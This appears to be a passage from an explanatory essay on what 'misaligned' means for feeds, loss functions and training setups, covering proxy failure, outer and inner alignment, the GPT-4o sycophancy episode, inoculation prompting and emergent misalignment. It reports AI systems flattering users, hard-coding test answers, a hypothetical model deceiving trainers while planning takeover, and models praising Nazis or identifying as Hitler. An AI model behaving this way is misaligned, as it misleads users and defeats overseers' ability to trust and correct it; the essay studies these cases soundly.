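John and colleagues answer that people can describe such systems as if they had goals, whether or not anything in them represents those goals. Biologists often do this when they say that a heart is for pumping blood, and they call it teleonomy. John and colleagues admit that words like "goal" and "hack" are often metaphorical in these cases, but defend them as useful and concise.

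Several of the published commentaries object. Peter Nonacs, an evolutionary biologist, argues that whether a proxy has failed depends on which goal the observer chooses. A peacock's huge tail is a failed proxy if the peahen's goal is healthy sons, because it makes escaping predators harder, but an accurate one if her goal is as many grandchildren as possible, because sons who inherit it will attract more mates. Nonacs makes the same point about opossums. A newborn gains nothing in evolutionary terms by winning a teat if its body is too weak to survive to adulthood, so selection should favor a balance between the forearms and the rest of the body.

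Jonathan Bartlett complains that John and colleagues give no method for identifying a system's purpose, so researchers could make one up. He recommends a stricter test from the philosophical literature, under which a process has a goal only if the system spends energy on it and it helps keep the system going. A peahen looking for food passes this test, but it is far less obvious that a market does when its supposed goal is everyone's well-being. The article builds on David Haig's earlier work with one of its authors. Haig writes that "Markets and natural selection do not play games" and that they are not intentional agents. Tuomas Pernu asks whose desires determine what counts as a failure, since one system's failure is another's success.

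Even the Hanoi case is open to dispute. José-Miguel Fernández-Dols thinks the officials' real aim was to build an ideal France in Asia, which was impossible. Their French-style sewers were a perfect home for rats in a tropical city, and a better way of counting dead rats would not have solved that.

These objections weaken the theory of proxy failure more than they weaken the mismatch reading. If some people care about prosperity and judge a market by it, they can say that profit and prosperity have diverged without pretending that the market wants prosperity. Similarly, anyone can compare the two-post ranker's formula with the user's ratings without treating the ranker as if it had goals.

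But like the process reading, this view needs somebody to supply the target. For the peacock's tail, the only target may be the one a biologist picks, so it is unclear whether anything has gone wrong.

### One mechanism or one pattern

The psychologist Bruce Burns suggests that motives may matter after all. Rat tails might have worked reasonably well as a proxy if the residents had cared as much as the officials about getting rid of rats. He compares proxies with mental shortcuts, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. These shortcuts can lead to mistakes, but they don't become less reliable with use, perhaps because a person's memory has no goals that conflict with the person's own. If he is right, the remedy for proxy failure may be to align people's goals rather than find a better measure.

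This account explains Hanoi well but not feeds, because videos have no goals to align. The logarithm example involves no conflict of motives either. So a mismatch can do damage without bad motives, though bad motives often make it worse.

Whether the cases share a mechanism, as John and colleagues believe, is a further question. They can point to a common structure, in which something selects or rewards by a proxy that can be raised without serving the goal. They treat the causal and adversarial types as essentially the same, since these differ only in how the proxy gets raised, and argue that all four types fit their account. But they write that rigorous testing is still needed for their hypothesis that proxies and goals are less likely to coincide in more complex systems. They also concede that existing mathematical models are specific to their fields and that it is unclear what a model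 of the unified mechanism would look like.

Garrabrant had already taken the opposite view in MIRI's *New paper* (2018), which announced the classification. He wrote that Goodhart's law is "not a single phenomenon" and that proxies fail through at least four mechanisms.

One way to test whether the mechanisms differ is to see whether the same change affects both cases the same way. Optimizing less hard helps in the logarithm example, where stopping at 5 instead of 9.9 raises the user's utility from about zero to 3.22. It hurts in the regressional example, where choosing posts that score 2 instead of 4 halves their average quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a related result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong one, in which it is harmful, and show that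 which version applies depends on how often the measure is off by a very large amount.

This suggests that several mechanisms produce the same pattern, much as several diseases produce fever. Recognizing the pattern is still useful, because someone who has read about Hanoi will know to look for the equivalent of a rat farm. But to know what to change, an engineer has to find out whether the trouble comes from random error, extreme cases, a neglected attribute or people who exploit the formula.

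### A name that is already taken

"Objective mismatch" has a narrower meaning in model-based reinforcement learning, where a program learns to predict the results of its actions and uses the predictions to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers usually train the predictive part to be accurate, although they ultimately want reward, and they call this gap an objective mismatch. For example, a robot that has to pour coffee may become more accurate by getting better at predicting how the curtains will move, which doesn't help it pour. This narrower mismatch is an instance of the broader notion, but accuracy and reward are both already written down, whereas much of the difficulty with feeds is that nobody has written down what users value.

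Researchers who study the broader notion often call it misalignment anyway. Manheim and Garrabrant call their four types "simple statistical misalignments" that occur in both algorithms and human organizations. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use "misaligned" in their title for the gap between a proxy and a person's values. On the mismatch view, this usage can lead people to look for the wrong remedy. If the company replaced Felix with someone who didn't care about the bonus but gave the new person the same sheet, that person would be in Ruth's position and would still put post A first.

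## The view that the word is a metaphor

On the metaphor reading, only something with goals can literally be misaligned, such as a person who ranks posts for a user while chasing a bonus of his own. Calling a ranker misaligned compares it to a disloyal assistant, and as a literal statement this is false because the ranker has no loyalties. Sensible people still say it because they are speaking figuratively, like a driver who says that an old car refuses to start. People who look for a bad motive in a ranker may be taking the metaphor literally.

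### Wishful names

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called wishful mnemonics. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he should be proving, and he may fool himself more than anyone else. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's advice to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 understands something.

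Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that such words, even when meant only as shorthand, can mislead the public and unconsciously affect how experts see their own systems. For example, the DeepMind researcher who said that the Go program AlphaGo "thought it would win" presumably knew that it didn't think as people do.

Suppose the engineers behind the two-post ranker had named its weighted score WHAT_THE_FEED_WANTS, then followed McDermott's advice and renamed it G0034. Nobody would now imagine that the feed is disappointed when B comes first, but the user would still have the same complaint. McDermott's advice therefore counts against saying that the feed wants comments, but much less against saying that it is misaligned.

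LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, criticize the word "alignment" itself. In public debate it suggests moral harmony between machines and human values, while in technical work it usually means doing well on some narrow measure, such as a model of people's preferences. They call it "glosslighting" to evoke a word's familiar meaning while keeping a technical one to fall back on, whether or not the speaker intends to mislead. Their main concern is with developers and others who profit from hype, but critics of feeds can do it too. A critic might call a feed misaligned, let the audience imagine a scheming machine, and then, when challenged, say the word only meant a gap between a score and some ratings.

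LaCroix and colleagues also point out that in the days of symbolic AI, which relied on explicit rules and logic, developers would have called a misaligned system buggy. They offer "software bug or design defect" as a plainer description. This fits the navigation app that failed to add up its diversions, but not a ranker that does what its programmers meant it to do.

### Words that suggest an agent

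Some borrowed words are harmless. Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, note that "memory" has separate histories in psychology and computing, so people are unlikely to confuse the two senses. "Learning" is broad enough to cover both people and machines. But Shevlin and Halina want researchers to be more careful with words like "agency", "awareness" and "perception", because these can lead people to draw conclusions about a system's moral or intellectual status.

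One example is a neural network called ToMnet, which passed a test psychologists use for whether someone understands that another person has a false belief. It had observed many simple simulated agents and learned to predict what they would do. Psychologists would say that it was reading behavior, not attributing beliefs to anyone. Felix and Ruth show the same difficulty on a small scale, since they put the posts in the same order for entirely different reasons.

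"Misaligned" doesn't fit neatly into this classification. It is as harmless as "memory" when applied to wheels, but it can easily suggest an agent when applied to software that selects what people read. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Petersen and Almor that whether AI systems are described as agents or instruments influences how people divide responsibility for harm between a system and its creators. If "misaligned" has a similar effect, people may blame the ranker for a weight of 5 that an employee chose.

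### Firms as runaway AI

People also borrow in the other direction and describe companies as out-of-control AI. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang did so in a 2017 BuzzFeed essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He discussed Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that ends up destroying civilization. Chiang thought technology executives feared such a machine because they were picturing their own companies. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang*, he found it ironic that people wanted to align future AI's goals with human goals when society had done nothing to align Facebook's and Amazon's goals with the public good. The novelist Charles Stross has made a similar comparison, which Boucher summarizes as the idea that corporations are already "slow-motion AIs", or "slow AI" for short.

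Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) reads Chiang's essay as an argument about projection, in which people unconsciously attribute their own traits to something else. But showing why executives fear runaway AI doesn't show that they are wrong to fear it. Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) objects that most of the essay argues that technology companies really have unchecked power. If companies can do damage without intending to, AI might too.

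The two comparisons are also circular, because people explain what is wrong with a feed by comparing it to a runaway AI, and explain a runaway AI by comparing it to the kind of company that runs the feed. Neither comparison shows which of the things compared is literally misaligned. "Slow AI" is clearly a figure of speech, since a corporation consists largely of people, who can resign or leak documents. But Chiang's remark about Facebook's goals may be literally true, either because a company can have goals or because he means the goals of the people who run it.

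### Flies that decide

The philosopher Carrie Figdor thinks people are too quick to call such language metaphorical. Her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018) is about claims in scientific papers that fruit flies make decisions and neurons have preferences. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she considers four interpretations of these words, namely that they are nonsense, metaphors, technical terms for something different, or literal terms with the same meaning as when applied to people. She defends the last, which she calls Literalism. In her view, someone who calls these words metaphors has simply assumed that their ordinary meaning applies only to humans.

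Figdor's main evidence, set out in the blog post *2. The Evidence*, comes from mathematical models. One of them describes how people choose between two options, such as whether two pictures are the same. In this model, evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold, so when the pictures are unclear, a person can decide quickly or accurately but not both. Researchers later found that the model fits fruit flies choosing between two strengths of an odor. The flies did worse when the strengths were more alike, as the model predicts. Figdor takes this as strong but not conclusive evidence that flies make decisions.

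In *Why I am not a Literalist*, Drayson (2020) replies that equations for the flow of liquids also predict the flow of cars, but nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. She adds that other models of decision-making, which describe steps like identifying a goal and recalling the available options, have not been successfully applied to flies.

Drayson's point also applies to the economics formula that describes both a teacher with a bonus and a program in training. The shared formula doesn't show that the program wants to be paid.

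In *1. The Problem*, Figdor limits her claim to psychological verbs in peer-reviewed science, so it doesn't cover everything people say about feeds. In the discussion below the post, she also excludes popular phrases like "selfish genes". So far she has argued only about living things, though in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* she says that advances in AI may well remove this limit. "Misaligned" isn't a psychological verb, so literalism affects it only through the "trying" in Christiano's definition of alignment.

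Figdor claims that sentences about flies deciding are literal, not that they are true. People who favor the metaphor reading tend to miss this distinction. "The ranker is trying to get comments" could likewise be literal but false, and someone who says it may be mistaken about the ranker rather than speaking figuratively.

In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor discusses what she considers the strongest alternative to her view, that scientists use "decide" literally for flies but refer to something different from human deciding. She objects that its defenders have no principled way to separate the two, and that they treat the nonhuman version as inferior. The review replies that two capacities can be similar without one being a lesser version of the other. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020) argues that most such uses extend the words' existing senses, which may concern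 only behavior.

This middle option suits "misaligned" better than it suits "decide", because "misaligned" already had a sense that doesn't involve goals, and the stricter version of the process reading gives it a technical one. A misaligned feed is a different kind of thing from Felix, rather than a weaker version, and can be just as bad for the user.

### Guessing like a gene

Biologists who talk about what genes want usually don't claim that genes literally want anything. In *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, Ågren and Patten (2022) defend the practice as long as a mathematical model licenses it. A biologist may ask what she would do if she were a gene trying to get into the next generation, but she then has to build the model to check her answer.

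They give an example in which the check was badly needed. Females have two X chromosomes and males have one, so an X chromosome spends two-thirds of its time in females. A gene on it should therefore "want" to help females, even at some cost to males. But in Patten's mathematical model, variants spread more easily when they helped males. The model assumed that one copy of a gene in a male has as much effect as two copies in a female. Without this assumption, variants that helped females could spread more easily. The guess was right about what would benefit the gene, but it didn't establish whether the gene could bring that about.

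People can also reason about a ranker by imagining themselves in its place. If I were the two-post ranker and wanted comments, I would put the insulting post first. I might also save a worse insult for when the user was about to close the app, and I would hide the "not interested" button. Only the first guess matches the formula. The second is wrong because the formula doesn't include how long the user will stay, and the third is wrong because sorting posts can't hide the button.

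This method also works well for feeds, and is often easier to apply to them than to genes, because engineers can run the actual formula instead of a simplified model. But it justifies only the guesses that pass the check. Ågren and Patten warn that even sensible reasoning about genes can mislead. The argument that predicts conflict between a cell's nucleus and its mitochondria, which usually come from only one parent, should apply equally to chloroplasts in plants, yet conflicts between the nucleus and chloroplasts seem to be extremely rare.

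### Saying it without the word

One way to test whether "misaligned" is a metaphor is to replace it with a statement about objective and target and check whether any meaning is lost. For the two posts, a speaker could say, "This feed ranks posts by predicted clicks and comments, and it puts a post that the user will rate 2 above one that she will rate 8." A speaker who also means that better predictions make the feed worse, or that the company promised to serve the user, can add that in plain words.

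The same replacement doesn't work for Felix. "Felix ranks posts by predicted comments, and he puts a post that the user will rate at 2 ahead of one that she will rate at 8" is true, but it would be just as true of Ruth if her sheet counted only comments. The sentence leaves out that Felix will look for another way to earn his bonus if the company removes the comment button. To include this, the speaker has to mention what Felix wants.

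This result partly counts against the metaphor reading. If people agree that the replacement says everything they meant, they were using "misaligned" as literal shorthand. The metaphor reading is right only about people who feel that the replacement leaves something out. For them, the missing part may be the accusation that something that should have been on the user's side was using her. Much of that accusation is also literal, but it is about the company, which offers her the feed as a service and earns money from posts she regrets reading. Only the remaining part, that the feed itself betrayed her, is metaphorical.

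### What carries over from Felix

Even a useful comparison can lead to false conclusions. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites a 1985 warning by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that human terms can mislead people who lose control of the terms' connotations. A second test is therefore to check whether what people would conclude about a misaligned person is also true of the ranker.

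| Conclusion about Felix | True of the ranker? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| He does more harm as he gets better at the job | Yes, for these posts | Correcting the predicted chance of a comment on A from 0.02 to 0.10 moved A to the top |
| He may hide his intentions | No | It has none to hide. If the weights are secret, the company is keeping them secret |
| He will resist correction | Partly | Nightly retraining reverses a fault in the predictions, but the ranker accepts any new weights |
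| He will seek money or influence to get his way | No | It can only put posts in order. If it runs on more servers, people decided to buy them |

The first conclusion still applies because it depends on the formula, not on a motive. The third is the easiest to misjudge. Someone who expects the software to resist changes may be relieved that an engineer can change a weight in a minute, then surprised when the staff change it back because engagement has fallen. The answers in the table might be different for a recommender that planned many steps ahead.

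### Which uses are metaphors

Several uses of the word pass both tests and are literal. They include Epstein and colleagues' measurements of X's feed, Gibbons's badly aligned performance measures, and Vendrov and Nixon's complaint about platforms that optimize for clicks. None of these implies that the feed or the measure has a motive.

Other descriptions of feeds are metaphors if the feed works like the two-post ranker, including the headline that an algorithm disagrees with its user and the report that recommenders "try to manipulate" people. Russell's remark that the algorithm acts "like any rational entity" is an explicit comparison, but his claim that it does so to get more reward for itself could be literally true of a recommender that had goals.

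A user who calls her feed misaligned may mean it both literally and metaphorically. She is relying on the literal meaning when she asks the company to give comments less weight, but if she avoids pressing "not interested" for fear that the feed will retaliate, she is taking the metaphor literally.

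## Whether a loss function or training setup can be misaligned

A loss function looks less like an agent than anything else people call misaligned. It is only a formula for scoring errors, and developers normally release the finished model without it. In reinforcement learning, a reward function does the same job, but training increases reward instead of decreasing loss. AI safety researchers still often call such formulas misaligned, usually "outer misaligned."

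### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything. A learning algorithm searches for neural network settings that score well on the loss or reward, which they call the base objective. The network it finds may itself search through plans and rank them by its own standard, the mesa-objective. This is whatever standard happened to produce good scores in training, not one that programmers wrote.

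The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective, and it arises only if the trained model is itself an optimizer.

Their example is a program that learns to find its way through mazes and gets one point for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red, so the program could score perfectly by learning to look for either doors or red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a program that looks for red things will walk competently to the furniture. This failure is inner if the programmers wanted the program to reach doors, because the reward was right. If they wanted it to leave the building, and half the doors lead to cupboards, the failure is outer because the reward was wrong.

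An outer failure in this sense requires only the programmers to have a goal, not the reward function. Outer misalignment is therefore a kind of objective mismatch, with the programmers' intentions as the target.

It is harder to say when the gap is closed. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) asks whether we would like a model that was trying to optimize for the loss or reward. Hubinger also proposed a stricter test, which he called outer alignment at optimum. If L(M) is the loss of a model M, and L* is the lowest loss any model can have, then

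L is outer aligned at optimum if every M with L(M) = L* is trying to do what we want.

The word "trying" comes from the motivational definition of alignment. So under this test, whether a formula is aligned depends on the motives of the models that would score best on it, although the formula itself has no motives.

The word "every" makes the test hard to pass. One commenter pointed out that for any model with a perfect score, there is another that first hacks the computer's operating system and then gives the same answers. If the loss depends only on the answers, both models score perfectly, so no such loss can pass. Hubinger said he would include all of a model's input and output channels, so the hacking would count as part of its output. But the loss functions developers use usually depend only on the answers.

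### Birth control as an outer failure

Evolution is the standard example of the two gaps. Hubinger and colleagues treat natural selection as a learning algorithm whose base objective is, roughly, reproductive fitness. Most of the organisms it has produced, such as plants, follow rules that worked in the past. Humans also make plans, but their objective isn't fitness, so they may decide not to have children. Evolution has no programmer, so "misaligned" here means only that people's behavior doesn't fit a standard that biologists use to describe evolution.

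The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that birth control is an outer failure, although it looks like an inner one. No contraceptive pills existed in the environment where humans evolved, so a disposition to want them didn't reduce fitness there, and even perfect selection for fitness in that environment wouldn't have removed it. By contrast, he counts masturbation as a true inner failure because it was possible all along and presumably wasted a little effort, so more thorough selection would probably have removed it.

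His general argument considers a trained system that behaves badly. If the system got the best possible score in training, the best score went to a bad system, and the failure is outer. If it didn't, the learning algorithm failed to find a higher-scoring system, and the failure is inner. Inner failures can therefore occur only because optimization is imperfect.

Ngo objected that Wentworth's definition would make almost every problem after release an outer failure, because no training environment contains everything a system will meet later. He and Hubinger define outer alignment by the objective alone, and Hubinger evaluates that objective over all situations, including later ones. A person using birth control today scores badly on reproductive fitness, so Hubinger considers the failure inner. Wentworth later added a note that their definitions were reasonable, though he still found the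 names misleading.

In assigning blame, Wentworth includes the training environment, while Ngo and Hubinger look only at the loss or reward function. Wentworth's simplest case is a virus that evolved to spread among the rodents of one Pacific island and spreads poorly on the mainland. The virus has no goals and makes no plans. Spreading is still a sensible measure of its success, but the island prepared it poorly for the mainland. The maze program is similar. Its reward for reaching doors was fine, but it was trained in mazes where every door was red, and this caused the trouble.

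In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo offers two ways of drawing the line without looking inside the model. The first, which he calls Framing 1, considers how a trained system behaves in a new environment:

| Behavior in the new environment | Reward under the original function | Ngo's label |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | Any | Failure of capability |
| Competent and desirable | Any | Aligned |
| Competent and undesirable | High | Outer failure |
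| Competent and undesirable | Low | Inner failure |

The program that kept collecting keys it couldn't use is an inner failure under this framing, because its reward was for opening boxes. But when the new environment is very different, there may be several reasonable ways to apply the old reward function to it.

In Framing 1.5, Ngo therefore classifies a failure by the main cause of the bad behavior. The failure is outer if that cause was incorrect rewards during training, and inner if it was the system's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to generalize in one way rather than another. One could measure this by how much developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. If correcting a few rewards would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer. Ngo calls this a rough classification, since rewards and biases both contribute to everything a system does.

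### Rewards that nobody gave

In early 2023 Shah described a quiz he had given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first scenario, developers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers check each one, and if it is useful, they merge it and the system gets a reward. The programmers never misjudge a request during training. After release, the system builds farms in which people have to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

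The second scenario is the same, except that the system noticed it was in training. It was already planning to take over the world, and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful.

Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. But the second scenario only adds information to the first, so anyone who thinks the second is clearly inner should call the first either inner or ambiguous.

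Shah thinks the problem lies in the categories of outer and inner failure. Under Framing 1, which category applies depends on how much reward the original function would give the farms. If the function rewards the system whenever a person merges a request, the farms score extremely well and the failure is outer. If it rewards the system whenever a programmer judges a request useful, the farms score badly and the failure is inner. Both descriptions of the function fit everything that happened in training, because the programmers merged only useful requests. Another participant in the discussion added that it makes little sense to classify the failure by a reward nobody gave, since that reward had no effect on the model.

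Shah also considered judging only the feedback that developers actually gave. That avoids the question about the farms but requires deciding what counts as good feedback. If feedback is good whenever it rewards useful pull requests, both scenarios are inner misalignment. If good feedback rewards useful work only when the system does it for the right reasons, the second scenario becomes outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded a trick.

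He concluded that people shouldn't try to sort every failure this way, although some cases are clear. For example, a program that keeps collecting points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race was rewarded for the wrong thing. Christiano has said something similar in an interview. He doesn't think one can point to a system's outer and inner parts, and he mostly uses the terms for a two-step plan: find an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that adopts it.

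### The chisel and the statue

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, doubts that a loss function is the kind of thing that can be aligned with anyone's goals. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward changes a system without becoming the system's goal. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby." Those thoughts are about shops and friends rather than reward. If a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can, the reward strengthens whatever made the robot notice and pick up the trash. The robot would come to value the button only if thoughts about the button had led to reward.

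A small example shows how this works in the policy-gradient methods he discusses, which make rewarded actions more likely. Suppose a chatbot gives a confident answer with probability p and a cautious one otherwise. Training adjusts one number inside it, θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the confident answer earns R₁ and the cautious one R₂, the average reward is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₂, and its slope as θ changes is

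p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂)

With p at 0.5 and rewards of 2 and 1, the slope is 0.25. A step of that size raises p to about 0.56. But if the chatbot never gives the confident answer, p is zero and so is the slope, even if that answer would earn a million points. Two reward functions that give the same rewards for everything a system tries during training will therefore train it the same way. In Shah's first scenario, the reward the farms would have earned had no effect on the system.

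A common reply is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for fitness without producing people who seek fitness. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it in training, such as reaching something red. Christiano uses the same example to warn against equating a system's incentives with its training objective.

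Turner's view also limits what people can conclude from the theorem about omitted attributes. The theorem assumes a robot that keeps raising its proxy as far as possible, but a trained model may not pursue the proxy at all.

Turner goes further in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022). He compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat rewards something other than what the trainer ultimately wants, but it is a good way of getting there. Turner writes that he can't form any clear idea of a real, running loss function that is "aligned with my goals".

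Treating a training objective like the score in a feed is a serious problem because the two affect the user differently. The two-post ranker applies its formula every time it orders posts, so the user gets whatever the formula favors. A training objective affects her only through the model it helps produce. A mismatch between the objective and her wishes might therefore do her no harm, and might even be part of a good plan.

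Some researchers think Turner's first claim is too broad. According to the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, which assumed that a system would have no information about reward early in training. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so that later training could strengthen reasoning about it. Turner still expects that ordinary training won't produce a system that mainly seeks reward.

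### Blaming a setup for what it favors

Even if Turner is right about what models want, people can fault a training setup for the behavior it reinforces, without assuming that the loss function or the model has a goal. A trainer who keeps giving a dog treats for lifting its paw, and never asks for more, will end up with a dog that lifts its paw. Similarly, if raters score flattering answers higher than accurate ones, training makes flattery more likely whether or not the chatbot cares about its score.

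Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy criticize reward functions more directly in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. People often write their beliefs about how to reach a goal into the reward, so that it treats means as ends. For example, someone who rewards a cleaning robot for using the vacuum cleaner is writing in a belief about how floors get clean.

A reward can be judged as a description of what people want, as in this criticism, or as a tool for producing a certain kind of model, as in the complaint about flattery. The treat for lifted paws is a bad description but a good tool. Turner's argument counts only against judging rewards as descriptions, since he too wants developers to choose rewards that produce good models. But a tool's results depend on the material and on how someone uses it. If the same is true of loss functions, nobody can judge one by reading its formula.

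### The flattering version of GPT-4o

The best-known recent case of blaming a reward concerns GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised steps to "realign the model's behavior" and reported 500 million weekly users.

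OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

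OpenAI gives no weights, but an invented example shows how a useful signal could do this. Suppose a user asks about her risky plan to put all her savings into a café.

| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total with weights 1 and 0.25 | Total with weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.925 | 1.3 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.825 | 1.5 |

Training favors the frank answer as long as the thumbs signal has less than half the weight of the primary signal. Above that, it favors the flattering answer. The thumbs signal scores flattery higher in both columns but does harm only in the last one, so the fault is in how the two signals are combined.

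This is a much clearer outer failure than the farms. The model was actually rewarded for agreeable answers, and under Framing 1.5 better weights would probably have prevented the problem. The example also meets the stricter condition for calling a process misaligned, since more training with equal weights would make the flattery worse.

But this evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide. OpenAI writes that the changes "may have played a part", and it doesn't report comparing versions of the model that differ only in the thumbs signal. Its tests before the release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The new instructions on Sunday night also reduced much of the harm before OpenAI replaced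 the model, so even here the behavior didn't depend on the reward alone.

### Training on cheating without teaching it

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test this more directly by keeping a model's training answers the same and changing the instructions that come with them. The technique is called inoculation prompting. In the usual kind of fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce a set of answers, and its loss on an answer y to a question x is

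−log P(y | x)

where P is the probability that the model gives to y. Inoculation adds a request for the unwanted behavior to x during training and leaves y alone. The researchers then test the model without the request.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on short math problems with correct answers written in Spanish and all capital letters. With no added instruction, the model went on to use both Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversations. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, it later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they instead added an instruction to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

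They suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted habit less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole during training. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering in Spanish. Its loss for the choice of language is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, and training can reduce this a lot by making the model more likely to answer in Spanish in general. If the instruction raises the chance to 98%, the loss is already only about 0.02.

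Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming problems that each came with one visible test. Every answer in the training data cheated by hard-coding the test's expected result. The researchers counted a solution from the trained model as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests.

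Ordinary training on this data taught the model to cheat. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that passes the visible test and fails on everything else, the model cheated less and solved more problems. With two of the four instructions tested, it did better than before training, even though all the training examples showed cheating. The paper suggests that the model could still learn correct syntax and how to follow instructions from those examples. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse, so changing the prompt isn't enough.

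The same group got similar results with flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, but the method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In the flattery experiment, telling the model to "respond" as if the user's solution was correct worked far less well than telling it to "behave" as if it was.

Developers usually try to improve a flawed reward. Wichers and colleagues instead change the prompt, which they describe as modifying "our instructions to align with our oversight", where oversight means the reward or other training signal. A cheating answer is wrong when the request is for a working program, but correct when the request is for code that passes only one test. The training signal is therefore misaligned with the first request and aligned with the second, although neither the reward formula nor the answers have changed.

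If the loss function is taken to include the training data, the new instruction does change it, because it now measures P(y | x′), where x′ includes that instruction. Someone can therefore still blame the loss function, but they are then blaming the formula, answers and instructions together, which make up most of the training setup.

### Misbehavior that training never showed

Other research suggests an even looser link between what training favors and what a model learns. A language model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, though neither behavior was in the fine-tuning data. This is called emergent misalignment.

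Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect by training models on insecure code and on examples of reward hacking. They also produced it with answers that only expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Answers expressing popular tastes didn't produce it. In all three cases, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broad misbehavior. The models still learned the narrow habit they were trained on. For example, the one trained on insecure code kept writing it.

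Earlier research had found that training on the same insecure code did not make a model broadly misaligned if the user requested it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested this in *Conditional misalignment*. They asked models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had another model judge the answers. They then repeated the questions with cues that resembled the training data.

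| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions with cues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chats | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The cue in the first row was a note saying that the user was preparing materials for a class and that the request was for legitimate purposes. In the other two rows, it was an instruction to write the answer in the form of Python code. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note, so the note alone doesn't explain the first result. The effect also varies between models. GPT-4o trained on the teaching examples gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the note.

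Inoculation left similar traces. In one experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. When asked for its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers inoculated ten other models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never identified themselves as Hitler when tested without such an instruction, but did so nearly every time when the researchers restored it. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" sometimes caused them to identify as Hitler.

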